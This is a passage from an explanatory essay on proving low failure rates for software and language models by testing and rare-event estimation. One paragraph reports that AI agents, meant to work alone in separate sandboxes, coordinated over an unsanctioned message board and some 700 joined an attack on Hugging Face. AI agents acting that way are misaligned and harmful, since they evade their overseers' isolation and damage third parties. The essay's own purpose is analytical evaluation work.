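A failure does not make the claim impossible, provided nobody changes the system afterwards. It raises the number of tests. These are the standard figures for rare failures, where h again stands for the claimed limit of one failure in h demands:

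| Failures observed | Tests needed for 95 percent confidence | Tests needed for 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0h | 4.6h |
| 1 | 4.7h | 6.6h |
| 2 | 6.3h | 8.4h |
| 5 | 10.5h | 13.1h |
| 10 | 17.0h | 20.1h |

If an assessor runs 3,000 tests and sees one failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 630, compared with one in 1,000 for a run with no failures. With one failure, it takes 4,744 tests in total to support a bound of one in 1,000. But an assessor who plans to accept the system after 3,000 clean tests, and otherwise to extend the run to 4,744, gives it two chances to pass. If the system's true failure rate is one in 1,000, the risk of accepting it is then about 7.6 percent instead of 5. The assessor should fix the stopping rule in advance.

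For the billing service, with its limit of 2.5 percent, 119 clean conversations would be enough, but the company is unlikely to get them. If the true failure rate is 1.8 percent, the chance of 119 in a row is about 11 percent. At that rate, the company would need a much longer test, and 25 failures in 1,400 conversations would be just enough to support the claim.

Daniels and Tudor write that the mathematics requires a record with no failures, so a single failure means starting again. This is true if someone repairs the program after the failure, but it is too strict if the system is unchanged. Regulators of safety-critical systems usually ask for a record with no failures anyway.

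### Hours of operation and life-critical rates

For a system that runs continuously, the assessor counts hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of surviving T hours is e^(−λT), and the same steps as before give 3/λ failure-free hours for 95 percent confidence and 4.6/λ for 99 percent. Butler and Finelli (1993) relate this hourly rate to the probability of failure per input in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A control program that reads its inputs K times an hour, and fails on each reading with probability p, survives T hours with probability (1 − p)^(KT). When p is small, this is almost exactly e^(−KpT), so λ is approximately Kp.

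Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, used a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, and calculated how long a tester would wait on average to see one failure.

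| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

In 1993, Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot measure the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. Fault-tolerant flight computers are expensive, so they thought nobody could afford to test more than about ten copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about testing that year.

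The difficulty comes from the number of inputs to test, though, and Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely. If a system receives one input an hour and a tester can run each in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to about 32 years. With one input a month, it falls to 16 days. They set these cases aside because a flight-control system reads its sensors at least ten times a second, and systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one.

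The exception matters for protection systems, which act rarely. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain had a target PFD of one in 1,000 for its software-based primary protection system and one in 10,000 for the hardwired backup, according to Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Showing that a system meets even the stricter target with 99 percent confidence takes only 46,000 tests without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume a PFD better than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, whatever the evidence.

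Small programs can be tested much more. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test environment at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 cases a second on one processor core, with the oracle taking most of the time. At that speed, the 4.6 million tests needed for a limit of one in a million at 99 percent confidence take four hours. Ashmore also points out that a program with three 8-bit inputs and three on-off flags has only 134 million possible inputs, so a 32-core computer could try them all within a day. Testing every input makes statistics unnecessary, at least if the program keeps no memory between runs. But Ashmore considers a million-hour requirement barely plausible.

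A chatbot is in some ways more like a protection system than a flight computer. Each conversation can start fresh, and thousands can run at once. Suppose generating and judging a conversation costs one cent and takes ten seconds, and 10,000 run in parallel.

| Claimed limit | Clean conversations for 95 percent confidence | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | 10 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3,000 | 5 minutes |
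| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $300,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $30 million | 35 days |

So a large AI company could run three billion short conversations despite the time barrier that Butler and Finelli described, but the tests would not be accurate enough to support the claim. A judge that wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000 would raise about three million false alarms for people to check, and nobody would know how many failures it had missed. The profile would have to be just as precise. Under the imprecise Dirichlet model, a kind of request that never appears in a log of a million conversations could still make up two in a million real ones, which is 2,000 times the limit. Rare-event estimation can reduce the number of runs, but it also needs a sound oracle and profile. The time barrier still applies to agents whose tasks last a day, because a limit of one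 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean agent-days to demonstrate.

### What a clean record says about the future

Littlewood and Strigini start with a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure and calculate the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. They use Bayesian statistics, in which the assessor begins with a prior distribution (how plausible each failure rate is) and updates it with the evidence.

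To represent an assessor who knows nothing, they give every failure rate λ the same weight. The chance of t₀ clean hours at rate λ is e^(−λt₀), so after the test the weight on each rate is proportional to e^(−λt₀). Scaled so that the weights add up to 1, this becomes t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours at rate λ is e^(−λt). Averaging this over all the rates gives

∫ t₀e^(−λt₀) · e^(−λt) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

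After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000 and a 0.1 percent chance of lasting another million. The assessor would have to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program even odds of lasting another billion. Nearly the same formula applies when counting demands instead of hours. After a million conversations without failure, a chatbot has about an even chance of getting through the next million and about a 1 percent chance of getting through the next 100 million.

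Their general formula also covers records with failures. With one failure in t₀ hours and the same prior, the survival chance is the square of the expression above, so the chance of another t₀ hours without failure is a quarter instead of a half.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that giving equal weight to every failure rate is unrealistic, because it makes a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as plausible at the start as a rate between 0 and 1. The more usual way to represent ignorance favours low rates, but it cannot be used when the test shows no failures, because the resulting weights do not add up to a finite total. Strong prior evidence would change the answer. However, they calculate that an assessor who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, after a failure-free test of only 1,000 hours, has to start with nearly those odds, so almost all of the confidence would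 come from the earlier evidence.

### Why repairing and retesting does not help

In practice, developers fix the faults that tests reveal. Reliability growth models use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict the failure rate after the latest fix, so they seem to support a claim of high reliability without a long failure-free run at the end.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the experimenters removed the first few bugs. The decline was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Butler and Finelli extended that line to lower failure rates. A flight program that reads ten inputs a second and must meet the 10⁻⁹ target for a ten-hour flight can fail on no more than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. According to the fitted line, the developers would reach that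 rate after removing 23 bugs. Finding the last one would take about 10¹⁴ tests, or 340,000 years at normal running speed.

For the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli also calculated a much easier case, with one input a minute and tests running 1,000 times faster than real use, and still got 19 to 66 years. These estimates are extrapolated from a handful of data points across some eleven orders of magnitude, so the individual numbers are unreliable. But rare faults generally take a long time to remove through testing, because a tester has to trigger a fault before removing it, and a fault that causes one failure in 10¹⁴ inputs takes about 10¹⁴ inputs to find.

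The models also assume that repairs work. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except a long run without failures, which is what the growth model was supposed to avoid.

### When the tests are not independent

Every formula so far multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the result of one test gives no information about the next. But failures often come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons. Several inputs in a row may fall in a region that the program handles badly. A first failure may corrupt the program's memory. Conditions may worsen for a time, as when an aircraft flies into turbulence. In a chatbot, a misunderstanding in the second turn can cause failures in the next ten.

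Suppose a tester scores 2,000 chatbot replies from 100 conversations of 20 turns each. Survey statisticians adjust for such clusters by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the cluster size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, and the 2,000 replies give about as much information as 190 independent ones. If none of them fails, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate per reply rises from 0.15 percent to about 1.6 percent.

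This correction describes the spread of an estimated rate, so it is only a rough guide to a record with no failures. Under the beta-binomial, a common model of clustering, a clean record would be equivalent to about 360 independent replies. In any case, the figure cannot fall below 100, the number of conversations. A cautious tester can treat each conversation as one demand and claim only 100 clean trials, which supports an upper limit of 3 percent on the failure rate per conversation. The tester also cannot use a clean record to choose ρ, because clusters of failures are visible only when there are failures.

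Salako and Zhao use a simple model of dependence that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It has two numbers, the failure probability x and the chance r that a failure on one test leads straight to a failure on the next. When x is small, a new cluster of failures begins on each test with a probability of about (1 − r)x, and a clean record of n tests has a probability of about

(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − r)x)^(n − 1).

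If r is 0.5, the assessor needs about twice as many clean tests as with independent results, and if r is 0.9, about ten times as many. If r is 1, every test gives the same result as the first, so tests after the first add no evidence. A system that fails once in 10,000 would then pass any number of tests with probability 0.9999.

An assessor who is nearly sure that test outcomes are independent may still be unable to justify confidence in a failure-rate claim after a long run of tests without failures. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor gives a 5 percent chance to positive dependence and another 5 percent to negative dependence, where failures tend to alternate with successes. As clean tests accumulate, the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs first rises, then levels off, and finally falls towards zero. It falls because a longer clean record better fits the suspicion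 that the tests could not have revealed a failure at all, perhaps because the cases were too easy or the oracle missed the failures.

This is a worst case because it places the assessor's 5 percent of doubt where it lowers confidence most. A more ordinary spread of doubt would lower it less. The result also no longer applies if the assessor thinks the system might contain no faults. With a 70 percent chance of perfection and a 5 percent chance of positive dependence, confidence under the paper's formula rises towards a limit of 93 percent. The worry behind the result is still sound, so before crediting a very long clean record, an assessor should confirm that the tests can fail, for example by checking that the oracle detects known failures.

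AI agents can make the problem much worse because they can influence one another. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. They ran in separate sandboxes (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 nevertheless communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

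Suppose a test had 30,000 agents and 700 of them joined an attack. An assessor who counted each agent as an independent trial would put the failure rate at 2.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 2.2 to 2.5 percent. That interval is too narrow, because all 700 agents joined the same attack, which grew out of one message board, and a second run of the same test might produce no such attack or one with thousands of agents. If nobody had set up the board, the assessor would have counted 30,000 trials without a failure and wrongly taken them as evidence that fewer than one agent in 10,000 would ever join an attack. Where agents can reach one another, it is safer to count the whole run as one trial, however many agents it includes.

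### Should standards give credit for statistical evidence?

Two widely used standards treat this kind of evidence differently. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets four safety integrity levels, each with its own range of failure rates. Annex D of its seventh part lists how much failure-free experience existing software needs for each level. The strictest level for on-demand systems covers PFDs between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, for which Annex D lists 300,000 failure-free demands at 95 percent confidence or 460,000 at 99 percent. These figures apply the same multiples, 3 and 4.6, to the stricter end of the range. The annex is non-binding guidance.

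DO-178C, the aviation software standard, says that an assurance level does not imply a failure rate. It offers no guidance on reliability prediction because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". As Daniels and Tudor quote it, the passage concerns predictions from development data, such as a program's structure or the rate at which developers find defects, so it does not directly address random testing. An earlier version was broader, explaining that its drafters had looked for a way to set numerical requirements for software errors and found none good enough.

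Daniels and Tudor think the aviation standard is right. Besides their examples of the hidden counter and the leap year, they argue that statistical methods equate a million copies running for an hour with one copy running for a million hours, although the first experiment cannot show that the software will last two hours. They add that defects cluster, so an assessor who sees a failure in one component should expect more there, and that simple failure-rate models don't account for this. A claim also applies only to the version and hardware tested.

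Ladkin answers that a statistical claim must first define a trial, with a known starting state and a definite end, and that Daniels and Tudor never do so. Once a trial is defined this way, running a million trials on one copy is practically the same experiment as running one trial on each of a million copies. Ladkin's model case is a reactor shutdown device that watches a single signal, issues one command if the signal stays high for a set time, and then resets all its memory. British regulators require statistical evaluation of such systems, and the chapter *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reports that the method has worked well for them. Ladkin is right about short conversations that start afresh, where a million parallel copies are as good as one copy run a million times. The objection still holds for an agent that works for weeks and accumulates notes, because one-hour runs can't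 show what happens in the third week, however many are done.

The dispute has practical consequences for a company Ladkin describes, whose software-based sensors predate IEC 61508 and have gone decades without a software failure. Without credit for that record, the company would have to rewrite the software to the standard's development rules, replacing a proven program with an untried one. Ashmore gives a different reason for estimating a program's failure rate. Suppose an accident happens if a mechanical part fails, with probability 10⁻⁵, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails with probability 10⁻². If the engineers treat the program as practically perfect, they will spend their effort on the mechanical part. But if the program actually fails one time in 100, it and its backup fail together with probability 10⁻⁴ (assuming independence). That is ten times as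 likely as the mechanical failure, so the engineers have been working on the smaller risk. They could have found this out from an estimate accurate only to a factor of ten.

Littlewood and Strigini object that the aviation approach in effect demands a very low failure probability and then accepts evidence that cannot establish it. Daniels and Tudor reply by citing the safety record of airliners under the standard. The record is strong, but citing it is also a statistical argument from failure-free operation, and it depends on future software and flights resembling past ones. Daniels and Tudor therefore rely on a form of the reasoning they criticise, though they apply it to a whole class of software rather than a single program.

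The supporters also warn against careless use of the tables. Ladkin agrees that nobody can simply look up a number in Annex D, and Ladkin and Littlewood call the annex's information sparse and sometimes misleading. They describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a critical product and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, far more than the table requires. The only plausible trial is a whole run from start-up to shut-down, including the exact sequence and timing of all inputs. Hardly any such sequence will occur twice, so they do not see how the client could show that future use will follow the same distribution as the logged use. Linux also leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to seed its random-number generator, so one run can affect the next.

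Besides an unchanged profile and perfect detection of failures, Ladkin and Littlewood require that the program be deterministic and in effect have no memory between trials, that its chance of failure stay constant, and that no unnoticed factor affect the results. Each of these conditions has to be documented. The program may use memory within a trial. For example, a program that watches for a rapid rise in temperature has to store recent readings, but it meets the memory condition if each trial covers the whole sequence of readings and the program resets afterwards. Unnoticed factors are harder to exclude. In one assessment, the developer was sure that the software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a jammer.

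The mathematics does not require software to be deterministic. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, distinguish being deterministic from being predictable, in reply to computer scientists who still hold that statistics cannot apply to software. A language model that samples its replies is not deterministic, but its trials can still be independent and have a constant chance of failure, as long as each conversation is drawn independently from the same profile.

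A chatbot with fixed weights and no memory between conversations meets the reset condition better than the client's operating system does. The other conditions are harder for it to meet, because no judge detects every failure, users change what they ask, and the service may depend on a search index or a hidden instruction that somebody edits without telling the assessor. For a limit of one in 1,000, an assessor can check these things well enough that 3,000 conversations without a failure support the claim about as strongly as the formula implies. For a limit of one in a billion, an unnoticed dependency that causes a failure once in ten million conversations would make the true failure rate a hundred times the claimed limit.

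## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

A clean run of random tests can show that failures are rarer than some limit, but measuring how rare they are takes many more tests. If a system fails with probability θ on each of N independent runs, the relative standard error of the measured rate is

√((1 − θ) / (N · θ)).

When the failure rate θ is small, the relative standard error of its estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so an error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures. That takes about a million runs at a rate of 10⁻⁴ and about 100 billion at 10⁻⁹. By comparison, 30,000 runs without a failure would support an upper limit of 10⁻⁴.

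Rare-event estimation needs fewer runs because it makes failures happen more often and then corrects for the change. Engineers used such methods in finance and manufacturing long before anyone tried them on language models. The work on language models starts with two papers that treat chance differently. Wu and Hilton (2024), as described by Parulekar and Liu (2026) in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, drew random inputs and asked how often a model that always picks its most likely next word would pick one particular word. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, took single queries, asked how likely a fresh reply to each was to show some behaviour, and used the answers to forecast the worst case among many more queries.

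Jones and colleagues start from θ(x), the failure probability for a single input x in the PFD sum, while Wu and Hilton average over inputs. Most of the newer methods estimate θ(x) for one query at a time, so someone must still combine the results using the operational profile to get a PFD.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the assessor draws runs from a distribution q in which failures are common, instead of from the true distribution p. Each run then gets a weight equal to its true probability divided by its probability under q. For N runs y,

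estimate of θ = (1/N) · Σ [p(y) / q(y)] · F(y),

where F(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average as long as q gives some chance to every failure that is possible under p.

In the ideal case, q raises the probability of every failure by the same factor. Suppose θ is 10⁻⁴ and half the runs from q fail. Each failure is then 5,000 times as likely as in direct sampling, so it has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁴. In 500 runs the assessor sees about 250 failures, and the estimate is 250 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ / 500, or 10⁻⁴. The number of failures has a standard deviation of about 11, which makes the relative error about 4.5 percent. Direct sampling would need five million runs to reach the same relative error.

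Now suppose the system has two equally likely ways of failing and q produces only one of them. Half the runs still fail, but this kind of failure has a true probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, so each failing run has a weight of 10⁻⁴. The estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the true rate. The calculated error is still 4.5 percent, so the assessor would report a 95 percent interval of about 4.6 to 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, which excludes the true rate of 10⁻⁴.

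More often, q gives the neglected failures a tiny probability instead of none. If q produced the second kind once in a million runs, each such failure would have a weight of 50. Of every 2,000 batches of 500 runs, about 1,999 would contain none of these failures and give an estimate of half the true rate. The other batch would give an estimate of about 0.1, a thousand times the true rate. The average over all the batches equals the true rate, but an assessor normally has only one.

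Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If r is the share of runs from q that fail, the squared relative error is

(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where D (the chi-squared divergence) measures how unevenly q raises the probabilities of different failures. With r at one half and D at zero, this gives the 4.5 percent above. D is hard to estimate from the samples because it depends most on the failures that q seldom produces. Assessors often check the effective sample size, which is high when the observed weights are nearly equal. As Yang and colleagues warn, a high value does not show that q covers all the failures. In the example where q missed half of them, the effective sample size would be perfect.

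The weights are harder to control for text because p(y)/q(y) is a product with one factor for each token (a word or part of a word). If a token's probability is 10 percent higher under p than under q at each of 50 tokens, the weight grows by a factor of about 117.

### Importance sampling on language models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. They compared a single reply to each request, made by taking the most likely token at every step, with 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

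| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 percent | 99.5 percent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 percent | 74.0 percent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 percent | 63.9 percent |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 percent | 27.1 percent |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 percent | 17.9 percent |

A judge model decided which replies were harmful, and with 10,000 replies per request, even a very low false-alarm rate can affect many requests. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on 63 percent of requests. This judge must have done better than that on Olmo's replies, since it flagged nothing for 82 percent of the requests, but false alarms may account for part of the other figures.

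For importance sampling, Angell and colleagues used an altered copy of each model that gives harmful replies more often, blended with the original to limit the size of the weights. They chose the settings on a tenth of the requests, then drew 1,000 replies per request. Most of the weighted estimates were close to the rates among the 10,000 direct replies. Across their tests, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also tried it on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, with 20 questions for each. It was never less accurate than direct sampling with the same number of replies, and it helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer.

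The comparison is weak at the low end of its range. At a true rate of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 direct replies contain about one failure, and a single failure is compatible with any rate from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison also excludes requests for which direct sampling found no failure, so it would miss any case where the method reported a substantial rate but direct sampling found nothing. Some estimates are far below this range, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, and the study had no way to check them.

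Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing events whose true probability they could calculate. In their main tests, the event is that a given token appears somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step, so even a run in which the token never appears provides information. For each run, the researchers added up the probabilities the model gave the token at each step until it appeared or the run ended. The average of this sum over many runs gives the true probability, with a standard error of about 1 percent for the rarest events, near 10⁻⁹.

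Iterative unalignment trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often and penalises it for moving too far from the original. The tests covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2. For 60 events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 95 percent of the estimates using 128 samples were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability. For 50-token outputs and events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, getting 95 percent of estimates within a factor of ten took about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Even counting the training of the copy, the method used about 950 times less computing than direct sampling.

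An error of a factor of 15 is good for so few samples but large for a certificate. An estimate with that much error can support a limit of 10⁻⁷ only if it is below about 7 × 10⁻⁹.

The computing needed for training also means that the method is more efficient than direct sampling only for rare events. Yang and colleagues tested events in which three given tokens had to appear in order. At a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻³, their method used about 60 times as much computing as direct sampling. The two used roughly the same amount at 3 × 10⁻⁵, and at 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ their method used 1/35 as much. When the three tokens could appear in any order, the largest saving in samples fell from about 2,100-fold to about 200-fold, probably because the copy had to cover all six orders. Realistic failures can happen in far more than six ways, so they may well be even harder to estimate.

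In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample rare outputs without building a second model. They cut a finished text at some point, have the original model write a new ending, and accept or reject the new version using a rule that favours extreme values of a chosen score φ. In the long run, each text appears in proportion to its true probability times e^(−λφ), where λ sets how strongly the rule favours extremes. They combine samples from several values of λ and reweight them to match the original distribution.

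Dorman and colleagues applied this method to TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, to study how often it writes text that is very hard to read. Yang and colleagues later ran the method on their token events, using 1.38 times as much compute as their own method. It was accurate for moderately rare events but produced no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Its inventors might have tuned it better, but the result fits how the method works, because a search that changes one text at a time can easily fail to reach a distant group of failures.

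### Splitting

Splitting divides the path to a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common. If a run must pass through a series of stages before it fails, the failure probability is the probability of reaching the first stage, times the probability of reaching the second from the first, and so on through to failure. Four steps with a probability of 0.1 each give a failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

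The assessor starts n runs, keeps the tenth or so that reach the first level, copies them until there are n again, and lets the copies continue separately. In the ideal case each stage adds 9/n to the squared relative error, so four stages give 36/n. Reducing the relative error to 10 percent then takes 3,600 runs per stage, or 14,400 in total, instead of the million needed for direct sampling. The real saving is smaller because copies that share a history are not fully independent.

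Splitting needs a score that indicates how close an unfinished run is to failure. When failures come without warning, the score doesn't help, and the computation goes to runs that only look dangerous.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, developed a version for text. The original model writes N replies in parallel, each with a weight of 1/N. At set points, the method groups the unfinished replies by how they seem likely to end, and gives each group about the same number of replies. The replies in a group share its total weight equally. If one of 100 replies seems to be turning toxic, the method might replace it, at weight 0.01, with ten copies of weight 0.001, which the model then continues in different ways. To keep the total at 100 replies, the method drops some of the ordinary ones and gives their weight to others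 in the same group. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failed replies at the end. The estimate is right on average however the assessor forms the groups, but bad groups make individual estimates very erratic.

The main test used TinyStories-33M and counted a toxic story as a failure. For one opening, directly sampling about a million stories produced 13 toxic ones, a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. With so few toxic stories, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers then ran each version of their method 40 times, with 14,336 stories per run.

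| How the method grouped unfinished stories | Average estimate | Spread between runs | Efficiency compared with direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model's internal activity, later by toxicity so far | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 times |
| By toxicity so far | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 times |
| At random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 times |

The best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and its estimates varied between runs by more than the rate being estimated. Another version's average estimate was within 1 percent of the directly sampled rate, but that average had a standard error of about 26 percent, so the close agreement was partly luck. On Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest rate in the main comparison was 2.5 × 10⁻³, and the method estimated it as 3.1 × 10⁻³ from 1,024 samples.

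Liu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for weighted ensemble when the definition of failure changes after the tests. For another opening, they lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the failure rate measured by direct sampling from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. They then estimated the new rate from the old samples. The method of Angell and colleagues gave 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, less than half the direct rate, because its sampler had been aimed at the old definition. Three of the four weighted-ensemble versions came within about 2 percent of the direct rate. The weighted-ensemble versions draw every continuation from the original model, so their samples also include replies that nobody had yet thought of as failures. This would help a certifier who expects disputes about what counts as harmful.

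Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem, in which the model is deterministic and only the input is random. They search through activations, the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token, because these change smoothly and text does not. The score is the target token's lead over the highest-ranked other token, and the event occurs when this lead reaches zero. The method raises the required score in steps. Between steps, it moves the activations at random while keeping their score above the current level.

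The method first fits a probability distribution to the activations that real inputs produce, to estimate which activations are plausible. Its estimates are only as good as this fit. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to the fitted distribution assigning too little probability to activations in the tails.

The tests covered 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, using models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion (2³²) random inputs, so a token with probability 10⁻⁹ would be expected to appear only about four times. Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Their other method, which recombines parts of different activations as if they were independent, tended to overestimate. Splitting came closer to the true values on average but was more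 erratic from token to token.

Which method is best then depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p of a true probability t with the Itakura–Saito loss,

t/p − ln(t/p) − 1.

Under this rule, the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so a single zero makes a method's average score meaningless. Parulekar and Liu use a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the assessor choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. It is a proper scoring rule, so the true probability always gets the best score. With roughly equal penalties, splitting scored best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. With heavy penalties for underestimates, the method that overestimates scored best. A certifier has good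 reason to avoid underestimates, but could also take the less biased estimate and add a safety margin of known size.

### Extrapolation

Extrapolation means measuring the failure rate under conditions where failures are common and extending the trend to conditions where they are rare. Suppose a system fails 10 percent of the time when some test condition is at setting 4 and 1 percent of the time at setting 3. If each further step down also cuts the rate tenfold, the rate at setting 0 is 10⁻⁵. But if each step below 3 cuts it only fivefold, the rate at setting 0 is 8 × 10⁻⁵, and the measurements at 3 and 4 would be the same in either case.

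In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) used this approach on versions of the model Qwen3-8B trained further to write secure code. In one task, the model writes code that compares two secret passwords. It fails if it uses a plain equality test, because the time the test takes can reveal information about the secret. In 2,000 runs, usually neither the original model nor the retrained one fails even once, so an assessor can't tell whether the training helped. Direct sampling needed a few hundred thousand runs to show that it had helped.

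ALE uses a family of models indexed by α. The retrained model is at α = −1, the original is at α = 0, and failures become more common as α rises. ALE first finds a value α* at which failures are common but not yet close to 100 percent. It does this without judging any outputs, by measuring how far they have moved from the original model's. It then judges one batch of outputs at α*. In the password example, α* was 4.5 and 124 of 1,024 outputs failed.

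That one batch gives both the failure rate and its trend. The models' token probabilities show how much more likely each failed output would become if α rose slightly. The average of these changes (in the logarithm of the probability) over the failed outputs is s, the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. The estimate for any other setting β is then

P(β) = P(α*) · e^((β − α*) · s).

The same batch can also provide an importance-sampling estimate, so Reichherzer and colleagues could compare the two. They had 41 failure rates to estimate, all with at least five failures in direct sampling, and the lowest were a few in 100,000. Extrapolation came within a factor of three for 37 of them. On short expressions, where each failure takes a single form, both methods worked well. On longer functions they sometimes failed badly, as in the first four of these cases:

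| Direct rate (failures seen) | Extrapolation, as a multiple of the direct rate | Importance sampling, as a multiple of the direct rate | Share of real failures whose exact code also appeared in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ (21) | 1.31 (0.75–2.31) | 0.013 (0.0082–0.02) | 0 percent |
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ (5) | 0.86 (0.38–2.42) | 11 (0.19–52) | 0 percent |
| 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ (8) | 0.12 (0.058–0.26) | 0.041 (0.021–0.091) | 12 percent |
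| 3.9 × 10⁻³ (20) | 5.03 (3.22–8.20) | 1.32 (0.85–2.11) | 90 percent |
| 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ (18) | 1.86 (1.15–3.07) | 0.80 (0.50–1.33) | 94 percent |

The brackets give 95 percent intervals. The top row shows a real sampler missing the important failures. Importance sampling underestimated the rate by a factor of 77, and its interval excluded every rate above a fiftieth of the direct rate. Extrapolation did much better there because it needs only a trend that continues, even if the batch does not contain the same failures. In the fourth row the trend did not continue, and extrapolation gave five times the direct rate.

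Reichherzer and colleagues suggest using importance sampling as a cross-check on extrapolation. A large gap between the two estimates is a warning, as in the top row. But in the third row the estimates agree to within a factor of three, and both are too low, by factors of about 8 and 24. The last column explains most of the misses by importance sampling, but an assessor can fill it in only after finding the real failures by direct sampling.

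### From one query to the whole profile

A precise estimate of θ(x) for one query may be little help in predicting it for the next. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B gives a harmful reply with probability 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. The highest estimate among the 25 rewrites was 0.28. If users chose among these 26 wordings equally often, the average probability would be at least about 1.1 percent, more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

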